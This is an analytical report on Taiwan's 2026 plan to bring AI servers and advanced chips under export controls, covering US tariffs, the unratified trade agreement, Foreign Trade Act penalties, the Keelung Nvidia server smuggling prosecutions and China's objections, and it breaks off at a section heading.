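
| Date | US legal basis | General rate for Taiwan | Total for a product with a 5% ordinary duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (announced) | Emergency powers | 32% plus ordinary duty | 37% |
| August 2025 | Emergency powers | 20% plus ordinary duty | 25% |
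| 12 February 2026 (agreed) | Emergency powers | 15% including ordinary duty | 15% |
| February to 24 July 2026 | Section 122 | 10% plus ordinary duty | 15% |
| From 24 July 2026 | Section 301, forced labour | 10% including ordinary duty | 10% |
| 25 November 2026 (proposed) | Section 301, excess capacity | up to 15% including ordinary duty | up to 15% |

In December 2026 Taiwan's traditional exporters were therefore paying less than the rate in the agreement. The cabinet aims to return to 15% in early 2027 and go no higher, which would be an increase for most of them. Kung defended this aim by saying that Taiwanese companies need not fear the competition if Taiwan pays 15% and its competitors get no better rate.

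USTR is threatening to apply the proposal's alternative rate of 25% to all Taiwanese products, minus the Section 301 duty already charged on them, if it is dissatisfied with its consultations with Taiwan and with Taiwan's commitments. South Korea faces the same alternative rate. Taiwan's trade team said its discussions with Washington had made it sure that both sides would keep to 15%.

According to 張's summary, USTR's complaints about Taiwan are mostly about industrial policy. They include state-led research, subsidised finance, support for high-tech manufacturing, weak labour protections and past purchases of Russian raw materials under US sanctions, but not poor control of chip exports. The formal case for the new tariff therefore gives Taiwan no direct reason to restrict AI server exports, though the alternative rate might, because USTR alone would judge whether Taiwan's commitments were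 satisfactory.

The final tariff could also differ from the proposal. Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings* that the proposed duties would set back American efforts to reduce excess capacity worldwide.

### Whether the agreement is in force

The trade agreement did not bind either side in early December 2026. Under Article 7.5, each side must notify the other in writing once it has completed its internal procedures, and the agreement takes effect the day after the later notice. Taiwan's procedures include approval by its legislature, the Legislative Yuan, but the cabinet had not yet sent the text there.

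Cheng said on 26 November that the cabinet will submit the agreement and the January memorandum together, after the United States finishes its excess-capacity procedure and Taiwan confirms that it keeps the 15% rate, according to Newtalk's *美車何時進口零關稅？* (2026). Cheng expected USTR's final report in January or February. Since the hearing does not open until 25 January, the cabinet cannot meet its own condition before then, and a legislative review would follow. Taiwan had no completed procedure to report in December, so the agreement could not have taken effect, whatever the United States had done.

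The cabinet has been waiting for the same reason since the spring. On 4 March Chiou Chyou-huey, head of the economy ministry's industrial development office, said the government was still confirming with Washington which law would support the tariff terms, and would send the text to the legislature afterwards (Newtalk, *美規車降關稅 經部：待立院通過協定文本後啟動*, 2026). This caution is understandable because once legislators had approved the agreement, Taiwan would have to meet all its commitments, while the American rate could still change.

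Signing alone may have created a small obligation. Under customary international law, a government that has signed a treaty is expected not to defeat its purpose while deciding whether to ratify. It is debatable whether that principle extends to an agreement between two formally unofficial bodies. Even if it does, it would at most bar Taiwan from defeating the deal's purpose, and would not require new export controls.

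The memorandum has had more practical effect than the trade agreement. The Supreme Court's ruling did not affect Section 232, and the United States could grant concessions on car parts and metal goods under its own law without a vote in Taipei. Taiwan can also act without a vote on any promise its ministries already have the power to carry out.

### The argument over the agreement in Taiwan

The Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, wants the government to reopen the terms. Its caucus secretary-general, Hsu Yu-chen, called for this in a statement on 5 November, two days after the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress, as reported in 愛傳媒's *美國期中選舉後…許宇甄：賴政府應主動出擊爭取零關稅* (2026). Hsu argued that President Lai's government had opened Taiwan's market widely and promised more investment in exchange for a 15% tariff. Because the Democrats had since pledged to cut tariffs and the agreement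 had still not taken effect, Hsu said, the cabinet had a duty to review the deal and seek zero tariffs.

Hsu asked for a public list of the products on which Taiwan would seek zero tariffs first, with data showing that lower duties would help American consumers and manufacturers. Hsu also argued that Taiwan should lobby the incoming Democratic majority and Republicans who favour free trade, as well as the Trump administration. The cabinet had said only that it would communicate closely with Washington, which Hsu considered far too passive.

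On 25 November, hours before USTR published its findings, the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party urged the government to be careful and to prepare its response quickly. *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告* (應, 2026) reports that they also warned against letting Taiwan's local elections delay economic matters. Lai's Democratic Progressive Party was optimistic, saying the two signed documents had already set the rate at 15%. The cabinet again said it was in close contact with Washington.

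The cabinet gave a fuller answer the next day. Cheng said the American proposal had returned to the terms of the agreement and put Taiwan on an equal footing with its competitors. Cheng also said it would exempt 2,232 Taiwanese products, compared with 1,735 in the agreement. BowerGroupAsia's count for the agreement is higher.

The cabinet can present those extra exemptions as a benefit of signing early and staying on good terms with Washington. An opposition legislator could reply that the terms improved after the signing, so the February text was not the best Taiwan could get.

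Hsu is right that circumstances have changed a great deal. The Supreme Court struck down the tariff that Taiwan had made concessions to reduce, and traditional exporters now pay 10%. But the new Congress is a weaker reason to hold out, because Trump can veto a bill that repeals his tariffs, and Hsu acknowledged that any repeal faced political and legal obstacles. Reopening the deal would also put the Section 232 terms at some risk, and these matter for a much larger share of exports.

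Rejection looks more dangerous for Taiwan than delay. In June, scholars told Liberty Times that the United States might raise tariffs if the legislature voted the agreement down, and that Section 301 sets no maximum rate. USTR's later alternative rate of 25% gives a rough idea of how high tariffs could go. Delay has done Taiwan little harm so far. The cabinet has reason to wait and see whether Washington keeps to 15%, and the KMT has reason to see whether it will go lower.

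Export controls have hardly featured in this dispute. Hsu's complaint was about tariffs, market access and investment. Opposition legislators could therefore support tighter controls on AI servers to curb smuggling, while opposing the agreement that calls for them.

### Why Taiwan might act before the agreement takes effect

Taiwan is carrying out its promises at different times. It agreed to remove its tariff on American cars, for example, but Kung said in November that the agreement must take effect first and that the legislature must then amend the tariff law. Several ministries have prepared for the change, but importers are still waiting. Kung's plan for AI chips and servers has no such condition.

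Taiwan's legal obligations under the agreement would let it delay the export controls as well as the tariff cuts. Domestic law probably better explains why the controls are moving first. The economy ministry can restrict more goods by itself under the existing Foreign Trade Act, while lowering a tariff takes a vote in the legislature.

Taiwan has begun some work even on changes that need legislation. PTS reported that the Legislative Yuan held its November hearing on the Foreign Trade Act partly in response to the trade agreement's commitments, although the cabinet had not yet submitted the agreement for approval.

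Pending American decisions give Taiwan's government another reason to act. In early 2027 USTR will set a general tariff for Taiwan, for which it has proposed 15% but kept 25% as an alternative. Washington may later impose the chip tariff, and Taiwan will then want generous quotas and many exemptions. The clause that makes favourable tariff treatment depend on Taiwan's security measures has no legal force yet, but American officials can consider Taiwan's conduct without it, and Taiwanese officials know this. In June, Premier Cho Jung-tai said Taiwan was working through various channels to secure what it had negotiated, in the hope that Washington would follow the agreement in its Section 301 decisions, according to 中央社's *美301調查 卓榮泰：努力確保依ART對台做有利判斷* (2026).

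The July tariff suggests that Washington rewards promises in an agreement that is not in force. Article 3.9 commits Taiwan to ban imports made with forced labour. Cheng said the United States gave Taiwan the lower 10% rate because it recognised that commitment, according to 三立新聞網's *美國新關稅出爐！台灣獲10%且不疊加* (2026). The cabinet has an obvious interest in crediting its own deal. But Japan and South Korea had also negotiated trade deals with Trump and got 12.5%, which fits Cheng's explanation that the promise on forced labour made the difference.

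A similar reward for export controls would be harder to detect, because no American tariff rate openly depends on them. It would most likely appear in the quotas and exemptions for chips, because these are still open to negotiation, matter to the companies the controls would affect, and are already linked to security alignment in the January memorandum.

Acting early would weaken Taiwan's bargaining position, because it would give Washington something it wants before the American tariffs are final. Hsu has roughly the same objection to the rest of the deal. Expanding a list of controlled goods would weaken Taiwan's position less than most concessions, since the ministry could later shorten the list the same way it lengthened it. Waiting would also have drawbacks while smuggling cases were in the news. Because the controls would rest on the Foreign Trade Act, they would remain in force even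 if the legislature rejected the trade agreement.

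## Taiwan's earlier controls and the server cases that showed their limits

Taiwan's planned controls would rest on the Foreign Trade Act. The Act treats trade as free in principle, but Article 11 lets the government restrict particular exports and imports on grounds such as national defence, public security or a trade agreement (Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Foreign Trade Act*, official English text, 2019).

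Article 13 requires exporters to get a permit for products on Taiwan's controlled-goods list, which the Act calls "strategic high-tech goods". They must also declare truthfully who will use the goods and for what, and may not change either without permission. The economy ministry chooses which goods and destinations to control and publishes its choices in the government gazette and on its website. It also writes the detailed permit rules, which it amended in October 2023 (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2023). The ministry can do all of this without a vote in the legislature, but under Article 5 legislators must ratify any ban or control on trade with a whole country.

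### Which breaches are crimes

Exporting listed goods without a permit is always illegal, but it is a crime only if the goods go to a "restricted region", a destination that the ministry has designated for that kind of product. Article 27 then allows up to five years in prison, a shorter detention or a fine of up to NT$3 million (around $92,500, according to Tom's Hardware). A court can impose the fine on top of a prison sentence, and can also fine the company if an employee committed the offence in the course of business. Under Article 27-1, the trade regulator must suspend the company from trading for one month to one year, or cancel its registration.

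For shipments to anywhere else, Article 27-2 provides only administrative penalties.

| Export without a permit | Example | Penalty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods to a region restricted for those goods | a lithography machine to China | up to five years in prison, detention or a fine of up to NT$3 million, plus a trading suspension or loss of registration |
| Listed goods to any other destination | a listed chip to China | a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, a trading suspension or loss of registration |
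| Unlisted goods | an unlisted server to an ordinary buyer in China | none, unless a catch-all control applies |

The first two rows have the same maximum fine but differ in whether prison is possible and who investigates. Prosecutors can search offices and ask a court to detain suspects. The trade regulator can demand documents and inspect a trader's premises, but if the trader refuses, Article 28 allows only a warning, a fine or a suspension. A suspended company may still complete deals it made before the suspension, once the regulator has verified them.

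Taipei Times (2026) reported that the restricted regions for advanced chips in March 2026 were Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Because China was not among them, a trader who sent a listed chip there without a permit risked a fine, rather than the five years in prison possible for shipments to restricted regions.

It is not entirely clear which AI hardware was on the list. The same March report describes advanced chips as already controlled, while Kung's plan to add advanced chips and AI servers implies that at least some of them were missing. Both could be true if the list covered certain chips but not the newest ones or the servers built around them. An exporter would need a permit only if the hardware was on the list, but an unauthorised shipment to China was not a crime under the Act either way.

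Smuggling AI servers to China would therefore become a crime only if the ministry both added servers to the list and named China as a restricted region for them. Even then, a company that sent servers to Malaysia without a permit would face only administrative penalties unless prosecutors could show that the real destination was China.

The Act is also lenient about dishonesty. Article 17 forbids traders to obtain or use permits by fraud, or to act in ways that would damage the country's reputation, but a breach brings only the administrative penalties in Article 28. Prosecutors seeking a prison sentence for a false export declaration must use other laws.

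Goods that pass through Taiwan raise a similar problem. Article 13 requires permission before certain listed goods can pass through a Taiwanese port or be stored in a bonded warehouse on their way to a restricted region, and customs officers may detain goods that lack this permission. Since China was not a restricted region for chips, officers could not use that power to detain an AI server bound for China.

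### Why China was treated differently from Iran

In May 2012, *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012) reported that the economy ministry had drafted a revision to take China off the list, which also included Iran. China would normally count as unrestricted, except for a set of machines used to process silicon wafers, such as etching machines, ion implanters and lithography equipment. The draft listed 12 machines, the same as the number of categories Taiwan still controlled in November 2026, so the revision evidently went through in much the same form.

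The gap in the law came from a deliberate relaxation, at a time when nobody was smuggling AI servers. The ministry dropped its controls on finished chips but kept them on the machines that would help China make its own chips. In December 2019, in the only amendment to Article 27 since 2012, legislators doubled the maximum criminal fine from NT$1.5 million to NT$3 million. But the higher fine has no effect on chip shipments to China if Article 27 does not apply to them.

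Taiwan does not belong to the four main multilateral export control regimes, but it bases its list of controlled goods on their guidelines, and in 2009 it adopted the European Union's lists of military and dual-use goods, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taiwan Export Control Information*. Dual-use goods have both civilian and military applications. This approach lets Taiwan keep up with the regimes, but it worked less well for AI chips because the United States imposed its 2022 restrictions on its own, so a list modelled on European ones would not automatically reflect them.

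### The controls of 2025

Taiwan tightened its controls several times in the year before it signed the trade agreement. In June 2025 it put 601 organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, on its list of restricted buyers. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) links the decision to national security and efforts to curb the spread of weapons.

Taiwan had its own reasons to be wary of both companies. Huawei had obtained chips made by TSMC, and SMIC is TSMC's main Chinese competitor, so keeping technology from them protects Taiwan's industry as well as its security. But the timing makes it hard to separate Taiwan's motives from American pressure. The United States had restricted both companies for years, and it had announced a 32% tariff on Taiwan two months before the listing. For a government hoping for a lower tariff, listing the companies would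 have been an easy way to show cooperation.

The listing also added no criminal penalties. Article 27 defines the crime by the destination of the goods and does not mention buyers, so a company that sent Huawei a controlled chip without a permit would still have faced only administrative penalties under the Act.

In November 2025 the ministry proposed changes to its lists of controlled goods, including dual-use items. An official told Taipei Times (2025) that the ministry revises the lists every year to follow international rules. The ministry would take comments from industry during a 60-day preview and then issue a final notice. These yearly revisions are the best evidence that Taiwan updates its controls without needing a deal with Washington, but they mainly show that it usually follows other governments. They would probably have added AI servers only after other countries had agreed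 to control them.

Taiwan curbed chip sales to South Africa in September 2025 to retaliate for a diplomatic slight, not to address smuggling, China's army or an American demand. The episode shows that Taiwan's government was willing to restrict its most important export for its own political reasons and could quickly announce a permit requirement for a single country. It also shows how uncomfortable the government was with the curbs, since it backed down after two days. Restricting sales to China would cost far more and could bring retaliation from a much stronger government.

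### The server case in Keelung

The first detentions came in May 2026 in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, where prosecutors accused three people of forging documents to export Nvidia chips to China, according to Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026). The chips were inside Super Micro servers.

On 29 June, investigators searched Super Micro's regional headquarters in Taiwan and two Taiwanese companies, the distributor Albatron and the data centre operator Chief Telecom. 王 (2026) reported in *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* that they questioned six people and sought to detain three of them. On 24 July, investigators questioned a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, and a judge then ordered the manager into custody. That brought the number of suspects detained in the case to seven, according to TechNews.

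Prosecutors filed charges on 24 August, alleging that the defendants arranged the purchase of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, which fall under the American restrictions. Seventy-four of the servers reached Chinese customers. Taipei Times (2026) reported that customs officers noticed irregularities in the paperwork for the other 56 and stopped them from leaving Taiwan.

News reports differ on whether there are eight defendants or nine. Eight are charged with breach of trust and forgery over the servers. They include the Nvidia manager, two sales managers from Super Micro's Taiwan branch, Albatron's chief executive and the president of the company that bought the servers. The ninth, the head of an electronics company, is charged only in a related case about money taken from Albatron. Prosecutors charged this person and two of the eight with aggravated breach of trust under the Securities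 and Exchange Act, over the loss of about NT$39 million of Albatron's assets, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Another suspect, who runs the company that bought the servers, was still at large in August and had not been indicted.

Prosecutors sought the maximum sentence of five years for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager, whom they described as central to the release of the servers and evasive under questioning. They recommended leniency for two people in the Albatron case who had confessed and cooperated (王, 2026, *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*). On 7 December, Stan still referred to charges and accusations in the case and mentioned no verdict.

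Nvidia promised to work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrest of two former employees, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

### What the charges could and could not reach

None of the reported charges is for exporting AI servers to China. Forgery concerns the documents, and breach of trust applies to people who betray someone whose affairs they manage. Nvidia and Super Micro control who may buy these servers and forbid buyers from reselling them, so prosecutors could treat the sales as a betrayal of the companies by their own staff and associates.

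This worked because someone inside the companies had allegedly deceived them. If a Taiwanese company had instead bought servers with no conditions attached and shipped them to Shanghai under accurate paperwork, American law would still have forbidden the sale. But a Taiwanese prosecutor would have had no obvious charge to bring, because no one would have forged a document or betrayed an employer. The trade regulator could have imposed a fine at most, and only if the servers were on the controlled-goods list.

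Fines under the Foreign Trade Act were too small to deter this business. Prosecutors put the illicit proceeds from the 74 servers at more than $21.2 million, or roughly $287,000 per server. The Act's highest fine is less than a third of the proceeds from one server. Trading bans also do little to deter a company set up for a few deals.

On the other hand, the longest sentence prosecutors are seeking for the defendants under the existing charges is five years, which is also the maximum under Article 27 for smuggling controlled goods to a restricted region. Applying Article 27 to AI servers would mainly make people like the Keelung defendants easier to convict. Prosecutors would need to prove that the goods went to China without a permit, but would no longer have to prove that someone forged a document or betrayed an employer.

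Article 27 would also let a court fine the companies involved, while the August charges name only individuals. The fine is too small to matter to Nvidia or Super Micro, but the accompanying trading suspension could seriously hurt a Taiwanese distributor.

Prosecutors said the defendants had raised companies' compliance costs and badly damaged Taiwan's international image, but neither harm is an element of the forgery offences they charged. Article 17 of the Foreign Trade Act forbids traders to damage the country's reputation, but the penalty is only administrative.

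### The American charges and other cases

The US Department of Justice could charge diversion more directly in its own case linked to Super Micro, in which it accused three people of conspiring to unlawfully divert American AI technology. The US requires a licence to send AI servers to China or Hong Kong, so American prosecutors can charge the diversion itself and use any false documents as evidence of it. The department announced only charges, so the three may not have done what it alleges.

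That case drew attention to the gap in Taiwanese law before anyone was arrested in Taiwan. In late March 2026 Lai Chung-chiang, who leads the Taiwan Economic Democracy Union, a civic group, said the case had put the government in an awkward position because the people involved were Taiwanese and it had happened in Taiwan. He said the economy ministry and prosecutors had not acted and could not, because Taiwan had not listed China as a restricted region for high-end chips, and that the accused would only have to pay a fine.

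Lai was right about the Foreign Trade Act but too pessimistic about prosecutors, who found other charges within two months. The Next Web's *Taiwan moves to detain three over alleged illegal high-end AI server exports* connected the May detentions to a wider diversion network linked to Super Micro servers and presented them as a calibrated response to growing American pressure. The connection is weaker than it sounds, because that network dealt in servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips, an older generation than the B300.

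Taiwanese prosecutors have also pursued cases unrelated to AI servers. In October 2026, New Taipei prosecutors charged ten people over an alleged scheme to send two American companies' military-grade chips, whose resale is restricted, to China through Hong Kong, according to Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026). A new control on AI hardware would do little about chips like these. On 6 December the economy ministry said, without giving details, that several more cases of AI servers possibly sent to China through third countries were under judicial investigation.

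### Nvidia's filing of December 2026

The review of Taiwanese shipments that Nvidia disclosed on 4 December covers their compliance with US export rules and their effects on its accounts. Most of the filing concerned Nvidia's management. The board's investigation began on 8 November and covers possible breaches of export rules and the chief executive's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company. According to the summary of the filing in *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), Nvidia had also found serious weaknesses in its internal controls. Senior managers had not disclosed relationships that company policy required them to disclose, and staff had not passed on hotline reports. The company said investors should no longer rely on its earlier assurances about those controls or on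 its auditor's opinion of them. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) quotes a finding that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone". Nvidia said the weaknesses had not caused errors in its past accounts.

Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $30.3 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or about 26%. That share measures how much business passes through Taiwanese server makers, not how much hardware was diverted. Nvidia did not say how many shipments it was checking or that any had broken the rules, but it listed fines and other penalties as a risk if it found a breach.

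The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had asked Taiwanese server makers to pause shipments. In stock exchange filings responding to the report, Asus said its server business and deliveries were continuing under the applicable rules, and Compal said its operations were normal, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations* (2026). Neither statement rules out a request from Nvidia, since a company can operate normally while holding back a few orders.

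Nvidia's review concerns American rules because Taiwan had no equivalent. The economy ministry also had no such rules to enforce, so it could not punish unauthorised sales to China and had more need to remind exporters of foreign law. It had held 18 sessions in 2026 to remind businesses to follow Taiwanese and foreign export rules and to check their customers.

### Whether the cases would have changed the law without a deal

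There is a good case that they would have. Lai had identified the problem by March, and when legislators pressed Kung about smuggling in June, he answered that the ministry was already working on amendments. The remedy is also legally simple, because the ministry can designate goods and destinations by notice. Few politicians would want to defend a law that punishes unauthorised chip sales to Syria more severely than sales to China, which threatens to invade Taiwan.

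But Taiwan had kept that law for about 14 years, including more than three years after the United States restricted AI chips. When TSMC's chips turned up at Huawei, Taiwan added Huawei to its list of restricted buyers but left the restricted regions for chips unchanged. Leaders in Taipei had expressed discomfort about restricting an industry that has given Taiwan the world's fifth-largest stock market, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026). The Keelung case may have slightly eased the pressure for a new law, because it showed that prosecutors could seek five-year sentences under existing law.

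The order of events does not show whether the trade deal or the server scandal led to the planned controls. Taiwan signed the deal in February 2026 and made its first arrests in May, so it never had server prosecutions without a deal. The two causes are also not fully separate. If The Next Web is right that the arrests were a response to American pressure, the United States was partly responsible for the scandal as well as the deal. Washington's role should not be overstated, since Taiwanese customs officers caught the 56 servers and the alleged scheme dates from 2025.

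The server cases do not seem to have been enough to make the government act quickly. Taiwan announced its curbs on South Africa during a diplomatic dispute. But nearly seven months after the first arrests over AI servers, and with a trade agreement also calling for action, the ministry was still studying wider controls and consulting companies.

The cases would probably have led Taiwan to make unauthorised shipments of AI servers to China a crime eventually, though perhaps a year or two later. They are a much weaker explanation for why Taiwan would match American rules. The ministry could deal with a repeat of the Keelung case just by listing powerful servers and naming China as a restricted region for them. Almost any performance threshold would cover the B300, which is one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Taiwan might still have copied the American threshold for convenience, because its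 server makers already have to check their sales against it.

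## The October 2026 plan to control AI chips and servers

The plan became public on 9 June 2026, when Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Taiwan was considering much stricter controls on AI chip sales to China. Kung confirmed it in October. In early December the economy ministry was still reviewing the measures, and they were not in force.

### The June report

Liberty Times reported that Bloomberg's sources described the controls as part of Taiwan's continuing negotiations with the United States. Four months after signing the trade agreement, the two sides still had much to discuss, because the agreement calls for alignment but doesn't specify any chips or a performance threshold.

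Taiwan had already put some Chinese companies, such as Huawei and SMIC, on its list of restricted buyers. The new controls would restrict sales to all customers in China, The Straits Times reported. A Taiwanese seller would then need a permit to supply a Chinese cloud company that is not on the list, or a newly registered company buying on Huawei's behalf.

The June proposal was aimed mainly at servers. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China* points out that American rules already bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Chinese customers. But those rules do not physically stop anyone from diverting a finished server after a legitimate sale. A legal threshold would let Taiwan directly control the movement of assembled servers. TrendForce's *Taiwan Reportedly Mulls Tighter AI Chip Export Rules on China Beyond Huawei* (2026) therefore presented the proposal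 as a risk for server makers.

Bloomberg's sources also said Taiwan had agreed to "directionally follow" the United States, and senior officials on both sides would sign off once the details were final. This is some of the best evidence that the trade deal shaped the plan, because a government that wanted only to stop smuggling through its own ports would not need American approval. But the sources were anonymous, and "sign off" could mean anything from an American veto to a courtesy.

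### How the official explanation changed

The ministry replied the same evening that it would keep strengthening its management of high-tech goods to follow international export control trends and protect national security, 中央社 reported. It confirmed that Taiwan and the United States were discussing controls on high-end chips, but did not confirm the outcome Bloomberg's sources expected.

The "international trends" were largely American policy, since the United States had restricted AI chips on its own rather than through a multilateral regime. The ministry also published its updated list of restricted buyers that evening, which TechNews took as a sign that the ministry was determined to prevent the spread of weapons. The ministry could cite the update as evidence that it was acting, but adding companies to a list is a much smaller step than controlling sales to all of China.

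Two days later, officials at a press conference presented the issue as a joint effort against smuggling. One called the United States Taiwan's most important partner and said the two would discuss illegal transshipment "under the existing mechanism", according to Washinmura's *Taiwan to Tighten Chip Exports to China* (2026). The trade agreement was not in force, so the official probably meant another channel. If so, Taiwan and the United States could work together on diversion whether or not the agreement took effect.

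In an interview with Bloomberg on 12 October, published four days later, Kung cited the trade agreement itself. The ministry cited it again in November and December. Its public explanation had moved from international trends and national security towards the commitments to Washington, even though prosecutors had in the meantime charged the Keelung defendants, giving the ministry a strong domestic reason to act.

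### What Kung said and what he left open

Kung confirmed that Taiwan planned to add AI servers and advanced chips to its controlled-goods list. Liberty Times reported that sending restricted AI hardware to China would be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act once the measures took effect. Kung said that "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones", according to the English version of the interview that Tom's Hardware quotes.

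In that version, "some" applies to the measures, so Taiwan might copy the American performance threshold, for example, but not the American list of destinations. In Liberty Times' Chinese version, the qualifier applies to the goods, so Taiwan would match American treatment of certain items and handle the rest in its own way. That could be a modest promise, because Taiwan's list includes many goods unrelated to AI. Kung did not promise to match American controls in full in either version.

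Kung added that the measures would correspond to American ones because of Taiwan's commitments in the trade agreement. This does not explain why Taiwan would have the measures at all. Kung could have meant that Taiwan would have controlled AI servers anyway, and that the agreement affected only the design of the controls.

Kung also had reasons to emphasise the agreement. Washington was still deciding Taiwan's tariffs, and an interview with an American news agency was a chance to show that Taiwan was keeping its promises. At home, a burden on exporters is easier to defend if it helps to secure lower tariffs. But crediting Washington also made it easier for Beijing to portray the policy as American, which he would presumably have preferred to avoid. His statement is therefore good evidence that the agreement influenced at least some of the measures.

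Kung gave no start date and left most of the design open.

| Question | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which goods? | AI servers and advanced chips, probably those above a threshold of processing power |
| Which Chinese buyers? | possibly all of them, according to Bloomberg's sources |
| How closely would Taiwan match American rules? | "some" measures would correspond |
| What would the penalty be? | up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both |
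| When would the controls start? | no date |

The number of companies affected by the controls will probably depend mostly on the threshold. If the ministry sets it just below Nvidia's most powerful chips, the controls would apply to a fairly small number of expensive machines. A much lower threshold would also cover older servers that companies sell second-hand, often through dealers with little experience of export permits.

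### What listing would change for exporters

A Taiwanese company with an order for servers would first have to check whether the servers were on the list. If they were, it would need a permit for that export. Officials could then question the buyer's claims before the servers left Taiwan, and customs officers could compare the shipment with the permit.

Exporting listed servers to China without a permit could bring up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, but only if the ministry also named China as a restricted region for those servers. Press accounts of Kung's interview mention only the list. Kung said that unauthorised shipments to China would be crimes, so either he had both steps in mind or he described the penalty incorrectly.

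Smugglers could still disguise the destination by lying on a permit application. In the Keelung case, prosecutors allege that the defendants used false paperwork to send servers to China through Japan and Indonesia, Stan writes. But a permit system would give officials a chance to check whether a buyer in Indonesia really had a data centre, and a false application would give prosecutors useful evidence.

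Most permits would probably go to honest exporters. The Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export listed goods to any destination, so Taiwanese companies would also need permits for the servers they build for American data centres. The ministry could make this easier, for instance by letting one permit cover many shipments to a trusted customer. How it handles these routine sales may matter more to server makers than the ban on sales to China, because American law already forbids them to sell there without a licence.

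### How far the legal process had got

The ministry can list the hardware and name China as a restricted region by public notice. In late 2025, it allowed 60 days for comment on a draft before issuing the final notice. If it follows the same procedure, a draft published on 7 December 2026 would be open for comment until 5 February 2027. The final notice would set the date the controls start.

As of 6 December the ministry had not finished that process and gave no sign of having formally begun it, so Kung's October announcement was still only a statement of intent. Stan reports that the ministry said it was studying wider controls on advanced chips and other high-tech goods and discussing the plans with companies. The ministry did not describe the new controls or answer questions from the news agency AFP, whose report appeared in Hürriyet Daily News.

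The ministry cited both the trade agreement and the Foreign Trade Act as the basis for its work. The Act gives it the legal power to require permits. The agreement had not taken effect, so it could serve only as a political reason to use that power and a guide to what Washington wanted.

Separately, members of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party proposed an amendment to the Foreign Trade Act, which the Legislative Yuan's economics committee discussed on 2 November, according to Epoch Times Taiwan's *晶片輸陸 經濟部研議加強管制* (2026). The amendment would raise the current maximum penalty, but the party would need opposition votes to pass it.

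At that hearing, Wang Kuo-chen, a researcher at the Taiwanese think tank Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, argued that semiconductor supply chains were changing ever faster and that Taiwan needed rules that could respond more quickly, PTS reported. That is a reason to decide which chips to control by notice. Legislation makes more sense for penalties, because the ministry cannot raise them on its own.

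William Liu, who heads the trade regulator, told the hearing that Taiwan was still strengthening cooperation with the United States on the economic security part of the agreement. He did not commit the government to the legislators' text.

By December, six months had passed since Kung told legislators that the ministry would move quickly. Some of the delay is understandable, because several agencies had to agree and the ministry was consulting companies. The US also tightened its own rules in November, so officials who wanted to match them had to study the new version.

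Two deadlines in January 2027 might encourage further delay. The trade truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January, and their arrangements on critical minerals expire on 27 January, according to 商傳媒. If Taiwan announced a ban just before Washington and Beijing renewed their truce, it could anger China when the United States wanted calm. But USTR's tariff hearing opens on 25 January, and publishing a draft by then would give Taiwan's negotiators something concrete to show.

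### Beijing's objection and the risk of retaliation

On 10 June, the day after Bloomberg's report, Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) quoted an unnamed mainland expert who accused Taiwan's ruling party of serving as an American pawn. The expert called the chip industry a "certificate of loyalty" to Washington and warned that Taiwan could go from a "high-tech island" to a "hollowed-out island". Global Times is a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, so the criticism probably reflects official thinking, but it is not a formal government response.

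The accusation is partly right. Taiwan's ministry says it is acting on commitments to Washington, and Bloomberg's sources expected American officials to approve the details. But Taiwan also has its own interest in keeping powerful AI hardware from a government that threatens to invade it, and Taiwanese legislators, embarrassed by smuggling, were already demanding controls.

The warning about hollowing out applies more to the January memorandum than to the export controls. Factories would leave Taiwan because of American tariffs and investment promises, whereas an export permit does not require any company to move. The controls could still push a small amount of work abroad, since a server maker could avoid Taiwanese paperwork by assembling more machines in Mexico or Malaysia. It would gain little, however, because American rules would still apply there.

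Controls on every customer in China would seriously decouple Taiwan's economy from the mainland's only if Taiwan set the threshold far below the American one or later extended the controls to ordinary chips. Most of the chips and components that Taiwan sells there are presumably ordinary parts that a high threshold would not cover.

Retaliation is a more serious worry. In April China introduced rules against foreign sanctions. The rules apply outside its borders and give it legal tools to retaliate against countries that block its access to important products. Wu Chia-hsun, also of the Chung-Hua Institution, warned that Taiwanese engineers working long-term in Shanghai and other Chinese cities could face a higher risk of legal action or of being unable to leave, 商傳媒 reported.

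A Taiwanese company that complies with American law by refusing a Chinese order may already face this risk. A Taiwanese law would make the conflict more direct, because the company would be obeying a government that Beijing does not recognise. Chinese officials also have much more power over a Taiwanese engineer in Shanghai than over an American regulator. Tom's Hardware expected Beijing to respond to new curbs and noted that Beijing had condemned Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC in 2025.

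Taiwan could reduce the risk somewhat by writing a rule for all destinations and applying it strictly only where diversion is likely. But this would do little to placate Beijing if the ministry also named China as a restricted region.

### Compliance costs and unease in Taipei

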